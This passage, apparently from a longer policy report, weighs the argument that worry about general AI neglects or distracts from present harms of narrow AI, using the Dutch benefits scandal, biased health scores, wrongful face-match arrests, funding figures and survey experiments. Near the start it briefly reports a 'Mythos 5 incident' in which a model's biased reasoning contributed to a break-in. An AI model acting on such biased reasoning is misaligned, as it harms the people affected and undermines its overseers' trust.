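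The conclusion is that there is little need for such spending. Part of the appeal is that the same measures would also reduce present harms. A company that trained its staff not to trust AI output blindly would make fewer catastrophic decisions and also fewer bad hiring decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that many serious risks would shrink if people behaved better, but they reject the conclusion. They object first to step 5, arguing that a good reason to work on human failings doesn't justify neglecting everything else, and that people may need to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most.

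They also question step 1. Several research groups might each act sensibly but publish results that are dangerous only in combination. A defender could answer that failing to foresee the combination is itself a human frailty. But if every bad outcome counts as frailty, step 1 becomes true by definition and doesn't help identify what to fix. Once the defender names specific measures, these may include the AGI research that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

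Finally, people may not be able to overcome their failings well enough or soon enough. Swoboda and colleagues point out that leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so sharply about the risk that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. If superintelligent AI is an existential threat, there may be only one chance to get the response right, whereas people usually learn to handle a new technology by making mistakes with it.

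The Mythos 5 incident began with a human error, and a better checklist might have prevented the break-in. But Anthropic found the model's biased reasoning by rerunning the episode, and an investigator looking only for human error would have had no reason to rerun it.

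## The argument that narrow AI's present harms are neglected

Critics of the priority given to general AI usually start from people whom narrow systems have already hurt. They make what can be called the neglect claim, that these harms get less attention than they deserve. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. Narrow AI systems do serious harm now.
2. People who focus on AGI give this harm little attention.
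3. The harm deserves more attention than it gets.
4. So people who focus on AGI should change their priorities.

The other three steps don't fully support the conclusion. A harm may deserve more attention without deserving it from any particular group, just as a town may need more nurses without its firefighters having to retrain. The claim that interest in AGI causes the shortage of attention is separate and isn't part of the argument. The whole argument does depend on how bad the harm is, and there is detailed evidence about that.

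### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of families' childcare costs, from a third for those on high incomes to 96 per cent for some on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so a family can end up owing money without having done anything wrong. In 2013 the tax authority began using a "risk classification model" to find suspicious applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) uses official documents to reconstruct how the model worked.

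The model's developers compared past applications that officials had judged correct with others they had judged incorrect, and derived several dozen weighted risk factors. The model scored each new application by adding up the points for the factors it met. Applications with low scores went through automatically. If a family's score was among the highest, its payments stopped and a civil servant reviewed the case, without any information about why the score was high. One factor was citizenship, and applicants who were not Dutch citizens got higher scores.

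After the review, officials could reclaim all of a family's past benefit because of a missing signature on a childcare contract. Poorer parents owed the most because they had received the most. Parents who were labelled as fraudsters and owed more than €3,000 automatically got a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", and could no longer repay in instalments. The tax authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue weak cases. Some families lost their homes. The whole cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

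Amnesty International does not attribute all the harm to the model, and officials also chose targets by hand. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Harsh repayment rules then caused much of the harm, regardless of how officials had selected a family. The model helped determine who faced those rules, partly on the basis of nationality. This is serious harm from a narrow system, but it is only part of the harm the scandal caused.

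In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the benefits office had broken the law by using nationality in the model from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The office stopped using the model in July 2020. In a letter to parliament, the junior finance minister accepted a fine of €2.75 million for this and two related violations (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

Compensation has cost far more. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9 billion of a budget of about €11.3 billion, according to its answers to parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). It hopes to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027. In a quick initial check, 14,805 parents were not recognised as victims but were later accepted after a full assessment. Judges have ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to reach a decision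 by a set date, and it has missed nearly four in five of those deadlines.

The tax authority still uses other automated tools to choose whom to check. In *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) says it has serious concerns about whether the tax authority can justify the criteria in these tools. It considers the plan to test them a solid basis for improvement. The tax authority intends to finish testing the riskiest tools by the end of 2026 and then repair any faults.

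Other governments have used similar software. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its welfare recipients by a risk score calculated from 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' personal impressions, according to Lighthouse Reports. In Denmark, an algorithm uses nationality to help find people who have moved abroad but still claim benefits. Amnesty found that 90 per cent of the cases officials opened because of the algorithm were not fraud, as Fortune (2024) reported. Even a useful search for a rare offence will produce mostly false alarms, so that percentage alone does not show that the algorithm is bad. The stronger objection is that nationality helps determine who is wrongly investigated.

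### A health score and a face search

The best-known American case concerns software that hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied one widely used product, which did not use data on race, and the scores it gave to nearly 50,000 patients at a large teaching hospital.

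The software predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent on average about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score where the software automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing this difference in illness would have raised the Black share of those selected from 18 to 47 per cent.

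Obermeyer and colleagues took the problem to the developer, and together they found that predicting a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84 per cent. New York's regulators wrote to the developer's parent company, UnitedHealth, in October 2019. A 2024 federal rule gave health providers that receive federal money until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination from such tools. The size of the harm is harder to establish, because the study measured whom the software selected, not how many people became sicker from being passed over. Obermeyer and colleagues cite an industry estimate that tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year, but most of those people lose nothing.

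Police face searches go wrong in a different way. The software compares a picture of a suspect with a database and returns the most similar faces, even if the suspect isn't in it. If detectives then put the closest match in a photo line-up, a witness may well choose that person because of the resemblance. The line-up is supposed to be an independent check, but it can repeat the software's mistake.

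In 2018 somebody stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop. A facial recognition search matched a blurry frame of the security video to an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area. A security contractor who had only watched the video then picked him out of a line-up. Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours before the case was dropped. In 2024 Detroit settled his lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people solely because of a face match, or because of a line-up that followed directly from one.

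The settlement binds only Detroit. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after face matches without any independent evidence against them. It knew of at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested this way. The true number is probably higher, since suspects may never learn that police used a face search. Still, the documented harm is much smaller than in the Netherlands. This harm is also unusually easy to prevent, because detectives only have to look for other evidence before making an arrest.

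### What the critics ask for

Crawford and Calo (2016) helped to organise four workshops on AI with the White House and were worried afterwards about a "blind spot". Hospitals, courts and employers were already using AI, but researchers had no agreed methods for assessing its long-term effects on people. Crawford and Calo saw some value in three existing approaches. Companies followed the rules or fixed faults after bad publicity. Designers asked future users about their values but usually assumed that someone would build the product. Public debate concentrated on thought experiments, such as machines that might rule over humanity or a driverless car choosing whom to kill. Crawford and Calo wanted to add "social-systems analysis", which would study a system's effects on everyone it touches, at every stage from conception to regulation. They asked governments, foundations and companies to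 invest much more in it.

One of their examples shows what this could add. A machine-learning technique that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications worked well in most situations, but it recommended sending patients with asthma home, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Because the hospital knew about this danger, it sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as people who had needed further care. The technique's advice could therefore kill someone even if every record was accurate. A researcher had to know how the hospital worked to see the problem.

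The dispute grew sharper in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of language models by Gebru, Bender and colleagues, four of whom responded. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, and listed the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. It called for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for their products' output.

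Most of these harms come from general-purpose systems. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender make a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They mention wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and underpayment by employers who use management software, all of which narrow systems can cause. But they give more space to chatbots, the traumatised workers who label data for them, and employers who use them to cut jobs. These critics argue for attention to present harms, whatever kind of system causes them. Replying that safety researchers study today's chatbots therefore answers part of the complaint, but doesn't address harms like those to the Dutch parents.

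Hanna and Bender also write that language models cannot reason, which isn't tenable for the best models in late 2026. Bender told the BBC in May that company warnings about AI were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The claim that present harms are neglected doesn't depend on this skepticism about AI's abilities, since Williams would have spent 30 hours in custody however capable other AI systems were.

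AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, takes a more moderate position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, including those from increasingly powerful models, but rejects AGI as the sole focus. They make three main criticisms of longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. First, it treats AGI as inevitable, so governments ask how to live with it rather than whether they want it. Second, its estimates are falsely precise, because expert polls record personal judgements rather than observed frequencies. Third, they think its arithmetic only looks neutral, because if a calculation multiplies even a 1 per cent risk by a nearly infinite number of future people, no violation of anyone's rights today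 can outweigh the result.

This last criticism is weaker against the version of the argument that counts only people alive now, though that version also gives no weight to a false accusation of fraud. Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermists overlook risks with complicated causes, such as the risk that human rights violations could weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against an existential threat. They concede that showing how common this bias is would take empirical research.

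### Three meanings of "neglected"

A problem can be called neglected if it gets little attention overall, little in proportion to the harm it causes, or little from a particular community. Money is the easiest kind of attention to compare, although the available figures are for very different things. Loi and colleagues say that longtermism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, receive "outsized resources". They cite grants from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. The table lists the figure for those grants alongside several others.

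| Money | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy grants | $336 million | One funder's support for AI safety research, from an overview published in 2023 |
| British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute | £100 million | Initial public funding in 2023 for work on advanced models |
| Alignment Project, led by the same institute | £15 million | Funding at its launch in 2025 for research on keeping AI under control |
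| Ten American foundations | More than $200 million | Pledges in 2023 for AI in the public interest, including rights, democracy and workers |
| Humanity AI, also backed by ten foundations | $500 million over five years | Pledges in 2025 for work on AI and democracy, education, culture, labour and security |
| US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | About $455 million a year | Enforcement against all job discrimination, with or without software |
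| Dutch compensation scheme | €11.3 billion | Payments to parents and the cost of running the scheme, whatever part the model played |

These amounts cannot simply be added up for each side. Several foundations joined both American pledges, so some money may be counted twice. Much of Humanity AI's budget may go to subjects such as education that have little to do with faulty risk scores, and some of its security work could concern advanced AI. The Open Philanthropy figure is three years old and excludes all other donors.

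Even so, it is hard to argue that present harms get little money in absolute terms. The foundations' pledges are at least comparable to the published grants for AI safety. In 2016, Crawford and Calo cited a workshop on fairness in machine learning as a promising sign, and it has since grown into a large annual conference. Funders rarely separate narrow AI from chatbots, so narrow AI by itself may get much less than these totals suggest.

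The balance could also change quickly. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects people whose wealth has grown with AI companies to give away billions of dollars. He estimates that some employers already offer technical safety researchers starting pay of around $1 million a year, including shares. The table doesn't include that company spending.

The claim is more plausible if "neglected" means given few resources relative to the harm. Humanity AI's pledges average $100 million a year, and the Dutch compensation budget alone would cover them for more than a century. The model accounts for only part of that, and the size of the budget doesn't prove that spending more beforehand would have helped. But preventing the model's worst feature, its use of citizenship as a risk factor, would have cost almost nothing. Someone with the authority to inspect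 the risk factors only had to notice it and remove it. A fix that cheap is a good sign that a problem has had too little of the right kind of attention.

The same test can also favour general AI, since anyone who accepts even a 0.1 per cent chance that it will kill everyone will find the $336 million very small too. Both problems can be neglected relative to the harm, and it is hard to say which is more neglected because nobody has a reliable total for the harm that narrow systems do, let alone for the share that more money would prevent.

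There is little doubt that discrimination by risk scores is neglected in the third sense. MacAskill lists the current priorities of effective altruism as global health, factory farming, AI safety, biological risks and work on the movement itself, and such discrimination is not among them. Critics are right that this community gives the subject very little attention, but that is a criticism only if the community ought to be working on something else.

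### The specialisation reply

The simplest defence is that communities are allowed to specialise, just as a cancer charity isn't accused of neglecting malaria. Someone who has spent five years learning to detect deception in language models may have no talent for welfare law, and would probably help Dutch parents less than an ordinary lawyer would. A division of labour also lets each group develop its own methods, which matters because rerunning a model's reasoning is very different work from finding out how a hospital fills in its records.

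This defence works well for an individual researcher but less well for a community that advises governments on AI as a whole, because a minister who asks specialists in loss of control about the main risks may reasonably expect a complete answer. Loi and colleagues point to a technology fellowship, funded by Open Philanthropy, that placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement is evidence of access, but it does not show what the fellow advised. Specialists with such access should still say which risks they do not cover.

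The reply is also weaker for donors than for researchers, because a donor needs no new skills to pay for a discrimination lawsuit. Donors who still choose general AI need to show that their money does more good there, and having always funded it does not show this.

Another reply, from MacAskill, is that the AGI-focused groups should widen their agenda. He wants effective altruism to take on the whole task of making the transition to a society with AGI go well. He would add work on AI-driven persuasion, the use of AI in coups, preserving democracy, gradual disempowerment and the welfare of AI systems, among others. He suggests that perhaps 15 per cent of the movement's people should work outside its traditional causes for now, rising to 30 per cent or more. He also says most people don't need to accept longtermism to see the point, because the changes will come so soon.

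Part of this list overlaps with the critics' concerns. Gebru and Loi both worry about power concentrating in a few companies, and a project on democracy could interest people from either side. But the list contains nothing about risk scores, face searches or discrimination at work. MacAskill chooses causes by what AGI will change, so a program that has been treating people unfairly since 2013 has no obvious place among them. His essay is also a proposal, and he says that these newer fields lack the organisations and fellowships needed to take on many people, and that most of those interested should pursue other careers until these exist.

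### Laws without enough enforcement

A different reply is that existing laws already cover much of the harm from narrow AI. Discrimination was illegal long before it was automated, and rules on medical devices and consumer products apply to many narrow systems. There is no equivalent body of law for an AI system that escapes human control. On this view, general AI needs new thinkers, while narrow AI mainly needs officials to enforce existing laws.

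Critics can accept most of this and reply that officials often fail to carry out these tasks. The Dutch model was unlawful while it was in use. In 2017 the data protection authority received two warnings that the benefits office was misusing nationality data. The office falsely replied that it held no data on second nationalities and did not correct this until April 2019, according to the Staatssecretaris van Financiën. The fine came in late 2021, more than three years after the model stopped using nationality. It was about one four-thousandth of the compensation budget and came out of public funds.

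Parents could not enforce the law because they did not know about the model. When they asked which of their papers were wrong or missing, the tax authority often refused to say. Amnesty International therefore recommends three measures that would give people grounds to complain before they lose their homes: a public register of government algorithms, a compulsory human rights assessment before officials use an algorithm, and a ban on nationality and ethnicity in scores that law enforcers use to find suspects.

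Discrimination law is also hard to apply to cases like the health score, where the software did not use race and nobody intended to treat Black patients worse. American lawyers call it disparate impact when a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one group more than others. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission decided to close its pending ones. The commission's annual budget is therefore a poor measure of protection against biased hiring software, because a worker may have a legal right but find no agency willing to investigate.

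Weak enforcement supports the third premise of the neglect claim better than any of the funding totals do. It also changes what would count as a remedy. An inspector with the power to demand the code might have made the benefits office tell the truth in 2017, which more research papers on bias would not have done.

### Who bears the harm

The critics' other answer is about the people AI harms now. Gebru and colleagues name immigrants whom governments monitor with "digital border walls", gig workers who struggle to pay their bills, and artists whose work companies take for profit. They argue that these people should have a say in decisions about AI, which they think technology executives and industry-funded academics now control. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the statement, called ignoring active harms "a privilege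 that some of us don't have".

The three cases support this. The Dutch model gave foreigners higher scores, the American health score passed over Black patients, and Williams is Black, as are most of the other Americans known to have been wrongfully arrested after face matches. The victims also tend to have less money for lawyers and less influence over the agencies that made the mistake. Officials hear late about harm to people who find it difficult to complain, so complaint counts will understate the damage. A funder who relies on published figures should allow for that.

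People who prioritize AGI risk can reply that a catastrophe would kill immigrants and gig workers too, and that poor people usually suffer most in disasters. Concern for the worst off is therefore also a reason to take extreme risks seriously, though it does not cancel what the Dutch government owes the parents or what Detroit owed Williams.

Those duties fall mainly on the governments and companies that use the systems, but donors can help prevent the next case. Officials and lawyers will mostly handle the 8,703 Dutch objections still open at the end of 2025, but a donor could pay an investigator now to find out which factors the next benefits model uses.

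## Whether concern about general AI draws attention away from present harms

Many critics of the interest in AGI say that present harms get too little attention because influential people are preoccupied with AGI or extinction. This distraction claim adds a cause to the neglect claim. A critic can support the neglect claim by comparing the attention a harm gets with the attention it deserves, but to support the distraction claim, the critic has to compare it with the attention the harm would have got if nobody had worried about AGI, which can't be observed.

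Present harms can be neglected for reasons other than concern about general AI. The Dutch benefits office began using its risk model in 2013, when few governments gave AGI any thought, and the harm lasted partly because the office hid what it was doing. Simple trends in coverage can't show whether concern about general AI draws attention away from present harms. Suppose newspapers printed 100 stories about biased software in 2022 and 150 in 2024. Talk of extinction might still have reduced coverage if they would otherwise have printed 200.

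### *Nature*'s editorial and a reply

Concern about extinction spread quickly in the spring of 2023. The pause letter came out in March. In May, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said he was leaving Google to speak freely about the dangers. Also in May, leading scientists and chief executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Hinton by warning against science fiction presented as science and asked people to concentrate on today's problems.

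In June the journal *Nature* took the same side in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda and colleagues identify two causal claims in it. One is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to develop AI, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens calls to regulate them. The other is that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate discussion of risks and rules, so that other people go unheard.

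Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied that in risk management, the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold. NASA's management said it aimed for one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the real risk was about one in 100. For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests a limit at least as strict as commercial aviation's record of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. Anyone who wants to set the risk aside therefore has to show that it is extraordinarily small, and he argues that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to do so.

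This is a good answer to the editorial's dismissive passages, which called worries about existential risk "fearmongering narratives". It does not answer the distraction claim, because even justified worries can draw attention away from present harms. Price addresses this possibility only briefly. He accepts that time and money are finite, but argues that regulators have to handle both kinds of risk and would waste less effort by handling them together. That is sensible advice for avoiding a trade-off, but it doesn't show whether one happened in 2023.

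### The Distraction Argument

Swoboda and colleagues collected versions of the complaint from *Nature*, a blog post by Thorstad and press reports about campaigners such as Timnit Gebru. They rebuilt them as a single Distraction Argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to aim legislation at possible future AI.
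2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms that AI causes today.
3. So talk of existential risk distracts from dealing with those harms.

For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. The table summarises their answers.

| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract from present harms? |
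|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence that it does. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since the money could support work on both |
| Executives dominate policy debates | Partly. They are prominent, but so are academics, politicians and campaigners | Probably not. They had power already, and tobacco and energy executives usually played risks down | It could, but companies in many industries resist regulation |
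| Companies frame discussion around future risks | Limited evidence. Google, for example, publicly withdrew an image generator over inaccurate and biased pictures | Probably not | Somewhat, if companies also played down current harms |
| Politicians aim laws at future AI | Recent American measures suggest not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that talk of existential risk could draw some attention away from present harms. For example, someone worried about present harms might prioritize removing biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this would achieve little. If a company could afford only one of the projects these two people favor, it would have to choose between them.

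Their answer on investment is convincing, because ChatGPT appeared before investment and alarm surged and could have caused both. Their answer on companies is weaker. They cite a complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, and infer that the company would rather restrict discussion of all harms than promote discussion of future ones. But a company could silence its staff about present faults and still be willing to discuss the distant future in public.

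The evidence on politicians comes mainly from one governor and one president. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his reasons for the veto was that smaller, specialised models might prove just as disruptive. He had heard the warnings about advanced AI and still insisted on attention to narrower systems. President Biden's 2023 executive order also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

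The commercial motives are also less simple than *Nature*'s editors suggested. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was sceptical of futuristic predictions about AI and said its current problems deserved full attention. The claim that long-term concerns are a distraction may be as useful to a company that wants to avoid rules on its future models as talk of extinction is to another company.

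Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and has an obvious interest in the answer. This matters less than it would for a survey or an experiment, because readers can check the reasoning themselves. A more serious limitation is that the paper mostly finds a lack of evidence for the four effects, which does not show that they don't happen.

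### An experiment with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a psychological version of the claim, that people who read about extinction become less worried about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them in advance, so they could not later pick out only the ones that worked.

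Participants in three groups each read five headlines with their opening text. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style constant. Participants then rated statements about all three subjects. In the first study, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. In the second, they judged how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they judged capability, likelihood and impact.

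The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the effect on those ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

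| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18, p below 0.01 (first study) | +0.12, p = 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | Not asked | +0.14, p = 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36, p = 0.37 (second study) | +0.07, p = 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | −0.42, p = 0.051 (second study) | +0.11, p = 0.67 |

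Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study should give a more reliable estimate because it was larger and its participants rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. It found a slight rise in the rating, which could easily be due to chance. Unlike the second study, it had no British participants, but this probably doesn't explain the different results.

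Participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, regardless of which headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because an existential catastrophe is by definition far larger. Perhaps some were thinking about effects on their own lives. If so, the impact question is a rather poor measure of how they would rank the two risks.

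The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people care less about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about effects on budgets, laws or news coverage. By 2024 even the control group had already had a year of news about AI and extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines, not of the whole debate. Participants could also rate both risks as serious, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time. A few editors, donors and ministers could therefore shift their attention away from present harms even if the public stayed as worried about bias as before.

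### Searches, grants and laws

In late 2023, an analyst made an early attempt to look outside the laboratory for signs that concern about general AI draws attention away from present harms, and Swoboda and colleagues base much of their conclusion on it. The analyst, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety community than to the ethics community, examined Google searches, social media followers, grants and new policies, and described each piece of evidence as weak on its own. The analyst also compared the dispute with environmentalism, where people worry about both air pollution and climate change.

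Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the wave of concern about extinction from AI in spring 2023. In a simple statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright, although copyright searches rose overall during the period. The same rise was associated with an increase of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. Most other topics showed no clear effect. These results hold only if no unmeasured event affected both kinds of search, and a big product launch or lawsuit could easily have done so.

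Grants to critics of the industry did not fall either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, received $1.1 million over two years, up from $1 million over three. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so staff may have planned these grants before the wave of concern began.

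The best evidence for distraction in 2023 came from the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. Three of its four round-table discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise bias or misinformation, but thought existing international and national processes were better places to deal with them. Swoboda and colleagues compare this with climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave habitat loss and local air pollution to others. The comparison is fair only if someone else is dealing with bias and misinformation.

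Developments since then don't fit a simple story of distraction. American foundations made their largest pledge, the $500 million for Humanity AI, in 2025, after more than two years of public argument about extinction. The presidential order that weakened American enforcement against discrimination that year had nothing to do with AGI. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 sued over harm to ChatGPT's users, after worries about loss of control had grown considerably. The evidence on media coverage is thinner. Hoes and Gilardi cite research finding that alarmist British headlines about AI often took up existential themes, but this doesn't show which stories the coverage replaced.

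The lawsuits suggest that narrow systems may also lose attention to general ones even when nobody raises the risk of extinction. ChatGPT has more users and better-known victims than any risk score in a benefits office, so a journalist or state lawyer who wants to work on present harms may well choose the chatbot. This is a guess, but it would explain how funding for work on present harms could grow while cases like the Dutch one remained obscure.

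### A safety report with a narrower focus

When an institution changes its remit, officials usually record what they dropped and why, which makes it easier to look for a cause. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, environmental damage and copyright. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) left these subjects out of the second edition, which they limited to "emerging risks", defined as those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. In the foreword, Bengio says the team made the change after extensive consultation. He argues that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement other efforts, including a new United Nations panel on AI.

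The stated reason for the omissions, that another body could cover the missing subjects, fits the choices better than the distraction claim does. The 2026 edition kept its sections on fraud and blackmail, sexual images made without people's consent, unreliable products, and jobs, and fear of AGI would be a poor reason to keep those and drop bias. Concern about advanced AI still probably played some part. The series began at the Bletchley summit, whose declaration emphasised risks at the frontier, although it also recognised fairness, accountability and privacy.

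The other body, a UN panel, has since taken up these subjects, but after a gap and so far much more briefly. The UN General Assembly set up the panel in 2025, and Bengio is one of its two chairs, so he had some grounds for expecting the work to continue. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared in July, five months after the safety report. It discusses mass surveillance, discrimination against women and racial minorities, and the energy and water that AI uses. It lists environmental effects among the subjects on which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, partly because nobody measures them in a standard way. The report covers topics from farming to elections in under 50 pages, so it has little room for detail. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

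Both editions of the safety report cover only general-purpose AI, so the change was not a shift from narrow to general AI. The 2026 edition dropped the section on bias in general-purpose systems, such as a language model that ranks job applicants, but neither edition covered purpose-built hiring programs.

The UN panel does little to fill that older gap. It warns that people sometimes use general-purpose systems where task-specific tools would be safer and easier to assess, but it focuses mainly on general-purpose systems because, it says, companies and governments are deploying them at scale. The Dutch risk model would therefore fall outside the main subject of all three reports, and none of them gives fear of extinction as the reason.

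### The British institute's new name

The British government's AI Safety Institute changed course more openly. The government launched it in November 2023 with a promise to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four priorities for testing advanced AI: dangerous abilities such as help with chemical weapons, effects on society, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of control. The effects on society included privacy harms, biased outputs and "systemic discrimination".

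In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said its focus had been on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). Both statements are hard to reconcile with the institute's 2023 priorities, which listed discrimination alongside weapons and loss of control. But those priorities were a plan and do not show how much work the institute did on discrimination.

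The government's stated motives were economic growth and national security. Kyle presented the change as part of a plan to make Britain a centre of AI, which he said would be impossible unless the country could manage the risks. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) began with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announced a new team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office. He raised possible danger from the models themselves only in his last point. If concern about AGI had driven the change, he would probably have given loss of control more prominence.

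Critics of the decision also blamed security policy. Specialists in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* objected to a turn away from safety and towards national security. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, pointed to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign of a shift towards using advanced AI in defence. These critics care about present harms and had good reason to blame concern about AGI if they thought it was responsible.

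Worries about advanced AI may have shaped the institute from the beginning and made bias the easiest subject to drop, as a defender of the distraction claim could argue. But the same worries helped create the institute, a well-funded government body that might not otherwise have existed, and its plans included work on discrimination for the first 15 months. Measuring the overall effect would require comparing the work on bias that Britain lost in 2025 with the work it would have had if the institute had never opened.

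Kyle wrote that other parts of the department would deal with bias, through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance, which means checking that systems are fit to use. The letter gives no budget or staff numbers for either, so it does not show whether they replaced what the institute had planned. The AI Security Institute has also continued some study of everyday effects. It lists human influence and societal resilience among its research areas, alongside cyberattacks, alignment and control. It says its resilience team monitors how organisations deploy advanced AI and reports the risks to the government.

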